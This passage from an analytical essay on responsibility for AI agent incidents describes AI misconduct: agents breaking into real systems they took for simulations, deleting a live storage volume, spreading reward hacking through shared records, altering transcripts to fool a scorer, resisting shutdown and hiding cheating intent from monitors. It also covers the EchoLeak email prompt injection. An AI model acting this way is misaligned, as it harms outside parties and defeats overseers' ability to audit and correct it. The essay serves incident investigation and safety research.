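Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor. Such a person chooses the result but not the methods, and generally does not have to pay for the contractor's wrongs. The developer or deployer would more likely have to pay, for letting the agent commit money without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the loss if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay.

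Gervais and Nay take almost the opposite view. They argue that people who delegate more discretion should bear more of the risk, and should not be able to disown a deal because "the AI went too far". The two views are compatible if they concern different questions. The organisers might be able to hold Heyneman to the deal if he had given them reason to believe that the agent had authority, and he could then try to recover his loss from the developer. But he would have to pay first and sue afterwards, which would be hard for an individual facing a software company.

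### Giving agents legal duties

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to treating the harmful act as the agent's own. It proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which owe legal duties but need not have any rights, because an entity that can work out what the law requires and change its behaviour accordingly should have to do so. Although we blame the stabber and not the knife, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could tell that someone was about to use it for murder.

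Developers and deployers would have to make sure that their agents refused illegal orders, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. To establish what an agent knew, a court might presume that the agent knew whatever was in its instructions, or treat its reasoning trace much like a person's written explanation. O'Keefe and colleagues see this approach as a complement to vicarious liability, which offers little protection where legal immunities make the state hard to sue.

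They accept that agents will not follow the law by default. AISI's simulations suggest that agents are still far from doing so, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when its instructions forbade it.

The table applies the five scholarly proposals to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer in order to finish a lawful task.

| Proposal | What a court would examine | Who would answer for the break-in |
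|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Whether the break-in was foreseeable, and whether the company met an objective standard of care | The company that designed or used the agent |
| Gervais and Nay | The five factors, and whether the agent was serving its mandate | The company the agent acted for |
| Yao | Whether the log connects the task to the break-in, and whether the agent asked first | Usually the developer or deployer |
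| Mukherjee and Chang | The agent's goal, predictions and safeguards, as evidence about people | Each person or company, according to fault |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Whether the agent breached a legal duty of its own | Those who should have designed it to obey the law |

### Whether talk of aims is anthropomorphic

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what would frustrate it. A system can have such a disposition without feeling anything. Their definition responds to the many people who object that a program has no aims, and that calling its output a decision misrepresents a machine as a person. Critics of anthropomorphic language also find it hard to explain agents' behavior without goals. Masnick denies that the testing agents really went rogue, but he still explains what they did by a goal, saying they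 were doing what people had asked, which was to accomplish it by any means necessary.

The objection is stronger against richer human motives, such as spite. In another of Yao's cases, from February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. The agent may have acted out of spite, but it may also have been trying to get the code accepted, or it may have produced the sort of blog post that aggrieved programmers write. These explanations predict different behaviour. An agent that wants its code accepted should stop once it has succeeded, whereas a spiteful one might carry on. If a motive adds no prediction of this kind, an investigator has no reason to attribute it to the agent.

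### An agent that cannot pay

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies. In response, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity that has no money to lose and no body to lock up. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) pairs his question with a remark by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan that only humans respond to the incentives the law creates.

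This is a good reason not to make agents legal persons who bear their own liabilities, and Gervais and Nay reject personhood partly because nobody can punish or deter an AI system. It is a weak objection to vicarious liability, which never depended on the employee's ability to pay. Rajagopalan's research, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), shows that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders, whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. Vicarious liability likewise requires someone a court can hold to account, so it fails when an agent has no identifiable owner. The victim would then have to try to sue the model's developer.

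### Whether negligence already covers the case

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker the analogy of a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner did not intend what the tiger did, but knew it could happen, and is responsible for not locking the cage. If AI companies are like this owner, a court can examine their safeguards without considering what the agent wanted.

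Negligence does not cover every case, because a company's agent may do serious harm even when the company has taken reasonable care. Nelson's analogy supports a stricter rule. As Gervais and Nay note, American law makes owners strictly liable for harm done by wild animals, so the tiger's owner would have to pay even if the cage had a good lock. Courts hold the owner liable without attributing intent to the animal. Legislators could adopt the same rule for AI agents, and victims would be compensated without anyone asking what the agent had decided.

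A court that keeps to negligence may still need to ask what the agent was trying to do. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, and also from a model behaving much like a person committing an intentional wrong. To apply the second rule, a judge would have to distinguish an agent that exposes a stranger's data by mistake from one that breaks in to get it, even though the damage may be identical.

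## The case against choosing one category: accidents as failures of a whole system

Many safety researchers think it is a mistake to pick one description as the most useful, as each of the arguments so far does. They study plane crashes, chemical leaks and hospital errors, and find that accidents usually come from a combination of conditions that do little harm on their own. In *The Field Guide*, Dekker (2017) denies that root causes exist, because the factors behind an accident are "each necessary and only jointly sufficient".

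The PocketOS deletion fits this description well. The agent used a token it had come across, the token allowed deletion, and the deletion route had no delay. If any one of these had been different, the car rental firms would probably still have had their records that Saturday.

### Where an inquiry stops

An investigator works backwards from the harm and can always go back one more step. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the "root cause" is the event at which the investigator stopped. Investigators may stop at an event because it is familiar, because it departs from a standard, because it is the first one they reach that somebody could correct, or because it embarrasses the organisation least. Sometimes they stop because the evidence runs out. Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that inquiries often end with the operator because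 it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human.

Causes are also hard to trace back through a trained model. An investigator can follow a deletion back to the command the model wrote, but usually not much further. "The agent decided to do it" may therefore mean only that the investigator could trace the causes no further. An investigator can just as easily make the opposite mistake and stop at the harness because engineers know how to repair one.

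Leveson's example of the DC-10 airliner shows how ending the search for causes too early can lead to another accident. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor gave way. The pilot managed to land. Investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door. The company looked only for a way to stop handlers forcing the door, although a badly closed door could look properly closed from outside. In March 1974, the cargo door of another DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died.

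The baggage handler had contributed to the Windsor accident, so the manufacturer's explanation was incomplete rather than false. A single action can also have several true explanations. Before a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations, from the pilot's haste to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation data. She thinks all of them are needed to prevent a similar crash.

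### Latent conditions and failed controls

The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how such causes combine. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures leave in the system, and they may cause no harm for years. Reason compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm happens when holes in many slices briefly line up.

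If we treat the agent as the operator, its deletion of the PocketOS volume was an active failure. The token's excessive power, the missing delay and the backups stored beside the live data were latent conditions. Reason thinks the distinction matters because the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee, but people can find and fix latent conditions before an accident. He adds that the decisions behind them need not have been mistakes, so a latent condition is not always a design choice that someone should have made differently.

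The Swiss cheese model has a weakness when the operator is a persistent agent. The holes in the layers of defence rarely line up for a random slip, but an agent that keeps testing for exits is searching for those holes. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing what the agent is pursuing, which supports the decision view.

Leveson's own method treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people, procedures and software that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, which can happen even if no part has broken. According to the course slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, investigators list each controller's safety duties, unsafe actions and mistaken beliefs, and the context in which it acted.

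The slides apply this to Comair flight 5191, which tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, but nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilots believed they were on the right runway, and their chart did not show the current taxi route. The airport had faxed the airline a local notice, which the airline left out of the crew's flight papers. The air traffic controller, who was short of sleep and doing two jobs alone, cleared the flight without checking where it was. More senior officials believed their spoken guidance had made clear that two controllers should be on duty.

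This method explains everyone's conduct by what they believed at the time. An investigator could include an AI agent as another controller. At PocketOS, the agent apparently believed that the volume belonged only to staging, and Crane believed that his token managed only domain names. The decision view's way of explaining conduct is still useful here, but it applies to the people as well as the agent, and no single controller's decision explains the whole accident.

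### Blameless review

Software companies have adopted a related practice, the blameless postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes it as a written review that identifies an incident's contributing causes without accusing any person or team of bad behaviour. Its writers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The main reason, according to Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, is that engineers who expect punishment leave out details that others need to understand the failure. Engineers must still give a full account and help to prevent the next failure.

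The assumption of good intentions does not transfer well to agents. Reviewers can usually assume that a colleague who deleted the wrong database meant well, but investigators often need to find out whether a model made an honest mistake. Anthropic's July explanation of its incidents read much like a blameless review. The company described its models as having done their assigned task with misleading information. By September, it had found biased reasoning and recklessness. A reviewer can still be fair to the engineers without assuming anything about the model's reasons.

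### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues adapted this tradition to AI agents. Their system factors, which stay the same wherever the agent is used, are training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (their word for the harness code around the model). Contextual factors are specific to each use and cover how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could get.

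Cognitive errors come last in the chain, just before the harm, and result from the other two kinds of factor. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four steps and illustrate these with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website:

- **Observation:** the assistant overlooks a part of the existing code.
- **Understanding:** it fails to realise that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly.
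- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available.
- **Action execution:** it leaves out the code that should handle errors.

These are flaws in what the agent visibly does. Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

The framework sorts causes by their position in the causal chain. Whether a cause is a defect, a design choice or a decision depends instead on what someone intended, what they could have done differently, and what the agent was pursuing. Neither classification therefore determines the other.

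| | Defect | Design choice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Scaffolding that does not work as intended | A system prompt that forbids only some destructive commands | None directly, but training shapes what the agent pursues |
| Contextual factor | A tool that returns wrong information | A token with more power than the task needs | None directly, but the tools determine the agent's options |
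| Cognitive error | An agent that garbles a command it meant to give | None directly, but earlier choices make some errors likelier | An agent that deletes a volume instead of asking |

The word "error" is awkward in the last row. Ezell and colleagues use it for any failure to perform the intended task, including when an agent manipulates a shopper into buying a product instead of finding one that suits them. Such an agent may carry out its plan perfectly. Their detailed list has an entry for choosing or ranking goals wrongly, but someone who recorded only "cognitive error" would put a confused agent and a misaligned one in the same category.

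### What investigators need, and the EchoLeak case

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have three kinds of information. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffolding, including reasoning traces. System documentation should include a history of changes, and for serious incidents investigators may also need access to the model itself to reconstruct what happened. Information about tools covers what the agent could do with each one, how it got access, and the tool's state before and after. Scaffolding logs mainly help identify system factors and users' prompts contextual ones, while reasoning traces can help identify factors in all three categories.

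Much of this is sensitive, so public incident reports would contain only part of it. Developers and deployers would keep the rest in case investigators asked for it, but they may not keep it for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers had agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic stored nothing.

The evidence is also split between different parties. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a victim sees the harmful actions but not the account behind them, while the company hosting the model sees the model's inputs and outputs but not their effects elsewhere. Hugging Face could detect and contain the attack on its servers, but the attack traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible.

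Ezell and colleagues illustrate the framework with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues use public information to identify a system factor, because the scaffolding caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They classify the email, which was in an inbox that Copilot could read, as a contextual factor.

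They could not determine which cognitive error Copilot had made. It may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first error would call for marking the source of each text more clearly, and the second for changing the model's training or adding a filter that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The public advisories did not include the reasoning traces that might have shown which error occurred. Investigators could use the framework to identify this missing evidence, but not to make up for its absence.

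### Dividing the harm between two causes

People who accept that an incident had several causes often want to know how much each one contributed. An invented example shows why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose testers run an agent 10,000 times under each of four conditions, which vary whether the network is misconfigured so that it reaches the outside world and whether the model is disposed to carry on when it meets a real system.

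| Harmful runs per 10,000 | Model without the disposition | Model with the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Network correctly configured | 0 | 0 |
| Network misconfigured | 2 | 20 |

When both causes are present, there are 20 harmful runs. Correcting the network would avert all 20. Removing the disposition would avert 18, because the misconfiguration causes two on its own. The two figures add up to 38 because 18 of the 20 runs need both causes, so both figures count them. Each figure is a sound guide to what its repair would achieve, but the two are not shares of a total.

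The Shapley value does produce shares that add up. Economists designed it to divide a profit fairly among producers who had earned it together, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, and researchers now use it to divide responsibility too. One introduces the causes one at a time, notes how much each adds, and averages over every possible order:

- If the misconfiguration comes first, it adds 2 harmful runs, and the disposition then adds 18.
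- If the disposition comes first, it adds 0, and the misconfiguration then adds 20.

The misconfiguration's share is 11, the average of 2 and 20, and the disposition's share is 9, the average of 18 and 0. In effect, the method assigns the misconfiguration the two runs it causes alone and splits the other 18 equally between the two.

These shares depend on the baseline, or what counts as the absence of each cause. The example compared the model with one that never carries on regardless, but perhaps nobody sells such a model. The developer could argue that the fair comparison is with the best model on the market, which might produce 11 harmful runs on the misconfigured network. The network's operator could reply that no affordable test network is perfect, and that this model would have produced 10 even on an ordinary one. Each row below has no harmful runs at the baseline and 20 with both causes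 present.

| Baseline | Misconfiguration alone | Disposition alone | Misconfiguration's share | Disposition's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect network, perfect model | 2 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Perfect network, best model on the market | 11 | 0 | 15.5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary network, perfect model | 2 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The same 20 harmful runs are attributed mostly to the network under one baseline and mostly to the model under another. Researchers who use Shapley values to explain the outputs of machine-learning models have the same problem. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results, even though people often justify the method as the only one with certain good properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this variation as correct, provided that researchers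 say which baseline they used, because each baseline corresponds to a different question.

Even an agreed baseline would not settle who is to blame. Suppose no reasonable check would have found the misconfiguration, but the developer had seen the disposition in earlier tests and ignored it. Most people would blame the developer more, although its share on the original baseline is only 9 out of 20. If the operator had known instead, the blame would shift but the shares would stay the same. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, find a similar separation in American tort law, which apportions damage first by causation and then by responsibility. They represent this process with a weighted Shapley value. The weights for responsibility depend on a judgement about how each party behaved, so counts of harmful runs cannot supply them.

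### Causes that lie between agents

In the invented example, both causes were in place before the agent started work. A cause can also arise while agents are working together, as Vaid (2026) found in 17 experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy that test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

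When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of these, 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, but 94% did after seeing a cheat that the check had accepted. Every agent used the same model weights, so an investigator who tested one of the cheating agents alone would probably have seen it follow the rule.

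The record can't explain the first cheats, because a third of team agents cheated in the first round, when it was still empty. Vaid traced this cheating to a line that accurately told teams that the check accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents who saw that line cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who had an empty record and no such line.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Seeing a cheat may have partly suggested to agents that cheating was allowed and partly shown them how to do it, and a "rejected" label would remove only the first effect. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

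Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The shared record is therefore not enough to spread cheating unless the model is open to its influence, just as the misconfigured network in the invented example did most of its harm through the model's disposition. One could still call the spread of cheating a property of each gpt-5.6-luna agent, though it hardly appears when the agent is alone.

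The experiments support OpenAI's suggestion that its agents adopted goals from one another, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Cheating also did not always carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

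### Who answers when everything contributed

A company whose agent has done serious harm might welcome a finding that the incident had many causes and no root cause. If the training, the token, the network and the instructions all contributed, each organisation can blame the others, and perhaps nobody answers for the harm.

But naming a single cause does not prevent this. After the Windsor accident, McDonnell Douglas blamed only a baggage handler and kept its design. Listing every contributing condition would have made that harder.

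In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) also rejects a "no-blame" culture as "neither feasible nor desirable", because a small proportion of unsafe acts are reckless or malicious and deserve punishment. He proposes a just culture instead, in which people can report honest errors safely but know which behaviour is unacceptable. He considers recklessness, which means deliberately taking an unjustifiable risk, much more culpable than negligence.

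Reason finds the line by examining each unsafe act separately. He asks whether the person intended the act and its consequences, whether they knowingly broke a safety procedure, and whether that procedure was workable. He also uses Neil Johnston's substitution test, asking whether someone else with similar training and experience would have acted differently, given how things looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual only hides a problem in the system.

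OpenAI's on-call staff might well pass this test. On 27 June, they knew about the message board but not what would follow, and they had only vague rules about what to report. If other responders would also have let the run continue, the next question is whether other managers would have left the rules so vague. An inquiry can accept that an incident had a dozen causes and still find that one or two people fell short. Findings about individuals do not determine how much OpenAI legally owes Hugging Face, since a company may have to pay even if no employee was reckless.

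With agents, investigators can actually run the substitution test by putting another model in the same position and counting how often it does the same thing. The result shows where to look for a remedy, not whether the agent deserves punishment, and it depends on which model is substituted. An accepted cheat made cheating more common in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, so replacing one of them with another would suggest that the problem is the shared record, while replacing it with Claude Opus 5.5 would suggest that the problem is the model.

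## Did the model decide, or did it misunderstand?

Investigators can rerun a model in the same situation to see how often it repeats an action. To learn why it acts that way, they have to change part of the situation, such as the information the model has about its target, and see whether the action changes.

The defect, design-choice and decision views disagree about the result. If an agent attacked a stranger only because it had bad information, whoever supplied that information can prevent the next attack by correcting it. If the agent would have attacked anyway, fixing the information won't help much, and investigators have to look at what the agent was pursuing.

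### Three explanations and their predictions

An agent may act on a mistaken belief. It has read the evidence fairly but reached the wrong answer, and it would stop if it knew the truth. Its belief may instead be biased by its goal, so that it favours whatever conclusion lets it carry on. Or it may show knowing disregard, where it believes the target is real and off limits but attacks anyway.

The agent at PocketOS apparently believed that the storage volume belonged only to the staging environment. Suppose someone had told it, just before the deletion, that the volume also held live bookings. If its belief was an honest mistake, it would have stopped or asked. If its goal had biased the belief, it would probably have found a reason why the warning did not apply. If it already knew about the bookings, the warning would have given it no new information.

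| | When someone makes the facts plain | Errors in reading the evidence | What stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Belief and behaviour change together | Fall on both sides | The facts |
| Bent belief | The agent explains the facts away, or admits them and carries on | Mostly favour carrying on | Facts too blunt to explain away |
| Knowing disregard | Nothing changes | Few | An order, a barrier or a different goal |

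"Belief" here means what the model represents as true. Researchers infer this from what the model writes, how it answers questions and what it does. A model can be wrong about whether its target is real and, separately, about whether it has permission to attack that target.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, which looks like knowing disregard. But when Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model about its situation, 89% of the time it answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had authority to access the system. It gave an arrangement between a real company and the organisers as the most likely explanation.

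The table compares replays of this incident with replays of the two involving Mythos 5, the second of which AISI ran.

| Incident | What the researchers added | Replays in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Nothing | 69% |
| | A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| | A notice from the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
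| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 and the maintainer | 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 |
| | The same, with an order not to attack | 3 of 25 |

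Evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission made a large difference to its behavior, while more evidence that the company was real, which the model already accepted, made none. This fits a mistaken belief that it had permission better than a knowing decision to act without it.

But Opus 4.7 had done little to check that belief. It questioned who owned the site, or whether it was allowed to attack, in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked, it estimated, on average, a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Someone who saw that much risk should have checked before downloading users' data and deleting records. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which seems right, although the model may not have considered the odds until the researchers asked.

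### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the package incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of a simulation 72% of the time and otherwise did not address whether it was real.

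This comparison exaggerates the bias because the original model had read a prompt saying it had no internet access, and the copies had not. A person given the same briefing might also mistake a real web page for a good imitation.

The false briefing justifies a strong starting belief that the setting is a simulation, but a fair reasoner would still have changed its mind eventually as contrary signs accumulated. Suppose it starts out 95% sure, which is odds of 19 to 1, and then sees something four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to 19 to 4, or 83%. A second independent sign of the same strength lowers the probability to 54%, and a third lowers it to 23%.

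Mythos 5, by contrast, acknowledged possible real-world effects less often as it went on. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it did so in about 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions. The figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. The false statement in the prompt cannot explain this drop, because it was there from the start.

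When the model admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or scaled back its plans. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers promised that the operators would not read its answer, compared with 13% without that promise.

This evidence best fits a distorted belief. Knowing disregard does not easily explain why a single blunt line about the public internet completely stopped the model from taking its original route. Anthropic also looked for hidden knowledge with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. But such tools can produce unfounded output, and Anthropic considers the result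 inconclusive.

### The research model that stopped

Anthropic's research model ran a long series of tests to find out whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Copies of the model that saw the evidence one piece at a time classified 66% of it as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% for the original model.

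Later the model recognised a real company and stopped. In replays of up to ten actions from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and about an 82% chance within 300. If instead the model would continue in most runs however long they lasted, allowing more actions would hardly raise the chance of stopping. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

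This model acted differently depending on whether the situation appeared real. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. In another replay, they showed it only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real. It attacked nobody, but every time it looked for other targets that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching like this will have many more chances to make the convenient mistake of treating a real target as simulated.

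### AISI's replays

The AISI incident is a cleaner test of belief, because nobody had told Mythos 5 that it was offline. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary. For the experiments behind AISI's October post, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words such as "personas". They then wrote 16 clarifications. Some deleted or corrected details that the model had treated as signs of a simulation. Others stated outright that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that compromising the project would not lead to the flag.

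They ran 225 samples for each of ten models, 25 at each even number of clarifications from zero to 16. An AI tool with no internet access simulated the outside world for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change even with all 16. Only 25 samples included the explicit order not to attack, so the true rate of disobedience could be from about 3% to 31%.

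The model evidently had the facts it needed but may not have used them, so the gap between its answers and its actions does not necessarily show knowing disregard. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the rest, the model may never have reasoned about the question that the researchers put to it. That would be a failure of attention, which none of the three explanations describes well.

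Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as the explanation, partly because of the models' arguments, 15 of which they list as clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it cited the 2026 date, an argument it had also used during the package incident, according to Anthropic's July account.

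Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be invalid. Two other results are stronger evidence of bias. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more confident that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on, although an AI judge found that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of 25 runs.

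The replays have other weaknesses:

- The clarifications appeared in what looked like the model's own notes, which still listed the attack among its next steps. People would normally put limits in the system prompt or a message from the user.
- The gap depends on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite saying that this would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.
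- The outside world really was simulated. Mythos 5 raised this possibility about its tools in only 9% of runs, but the researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because it suspected a simulation so often.

To see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident, the researchers also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. When they held back, Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

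### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to knowing disregard. One agent wrote in its reasoning trace, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended. It often found them, and it found no agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task.

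Their knowledge did have some effect. One agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use. In another case, ethical objections stopped agents from trying to persuade a researcher to give them access to a private dataset. So the agents had some sense of limits, but in most cases the hope of learning about the scorer outweighed it. METR's AI analysts found this motive in 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

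METR could not run the research model, so nobody outside OpenAI has tested whether a plain order would have stopped it. Telling these agents that Hugging Face was real would presumably have made little difference, because they were not treating it as a simulation.

### The case for ambiguous instructions

Some apparent defiance has turned out to be confusion about orders. In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that some models, while working through maths problems, interfered with a script that was about to shut down their computer. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had been told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, but not which took priority. When the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting.

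*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) makes a broader complaint about research into AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. It compares this research to 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers read human abilities into the animals' behaviour, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. On this view, a quotation from a reasoning trace proves little without a comparison showing what the model does under other conditions.

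The instructions in the 2026 incidents were very ambiguous. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look, and the prompt in some of AISI's runs was misconfigured. Clearer instructions helped a great deal in replays. When Anthropic told its research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. In the incident Anthropic added in September, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times and failed because of a fault in the harness.

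But clear instructions were less decisive here than in the shutdown experiment. Anthropic inserted a message into the Mythos 5 transcript saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next action, in 55% when there was one turn in between, and in 40% when there were three. The instruction was equally clear each time, but the model had done different amounts of its own work since reading it. AISI's clarifications had also told Mythos 5 that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that alone did not stop it.

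Ambiguity explains why the agents had to interpret their orders, but not why they so often chose the interpretation that let them continue. If ambiguity were the only cause, we would expect them to at least sometimes ask what the orders meant.

The newer studies vary one condition at a time and report how often the behaviour changes, which addresses much of Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes. Their warning about human traits still partly applies. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology, and Järviniemi and colleagues admit that the motives behind it are difficult to analyse. They think the model was driven towards completing its task, and their results can be explained without a more complex motive.

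### Reasoning traces as evidence

Much of this evidence comes from reasoning traces, which can mislead, for example by leaving out the model's intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning but still cheated often, so anyone who read only the traces would have overestimated the improvement.

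A complete trace can also mislead if the reasoning in it is distorted. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read reasoning traces for signs of sabotage and severe recklessness, would have caught its incidents. The monitors caught all of them except Mythos 5's. The model's reasoning had convinced the monitor that everything was simulated, much as it had convinced Anthropic's staff in July.

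The record of an agent's actions can be false too. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, and METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its search missed some cases. The agents changed the record of what they had done but not their reasoning, where they wrote quite openly about wanting to fool the automatic scorer. In those transcripts, the reasoning trace was a better guide than the log of actions, though an investigator would normally assume the reverse.

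If an agent writes in its trace, unprompted, that its target is unauthorised, that is fairly strong evidence against the agent, because the remark does nothing to advance the task. A statement that everything is simulated is much weaker evidence in the agent's favour, because it gives the agent a reason to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI's models have suspected a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. They advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model said it was in a simulation.

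A model's admission deserves little weight when it comes in reply to a leading question. Opus 4.7 usually claimed to have permission, but when Anthropic's researchers asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had none. The research model likewise always admitted some bias when asked a question that described the bias. Both admissions were probably correct, but a model that tends to agree with its questioner might have made them even if they were false. The same doubt applies to the "confession" that Crane obtained from his agent.

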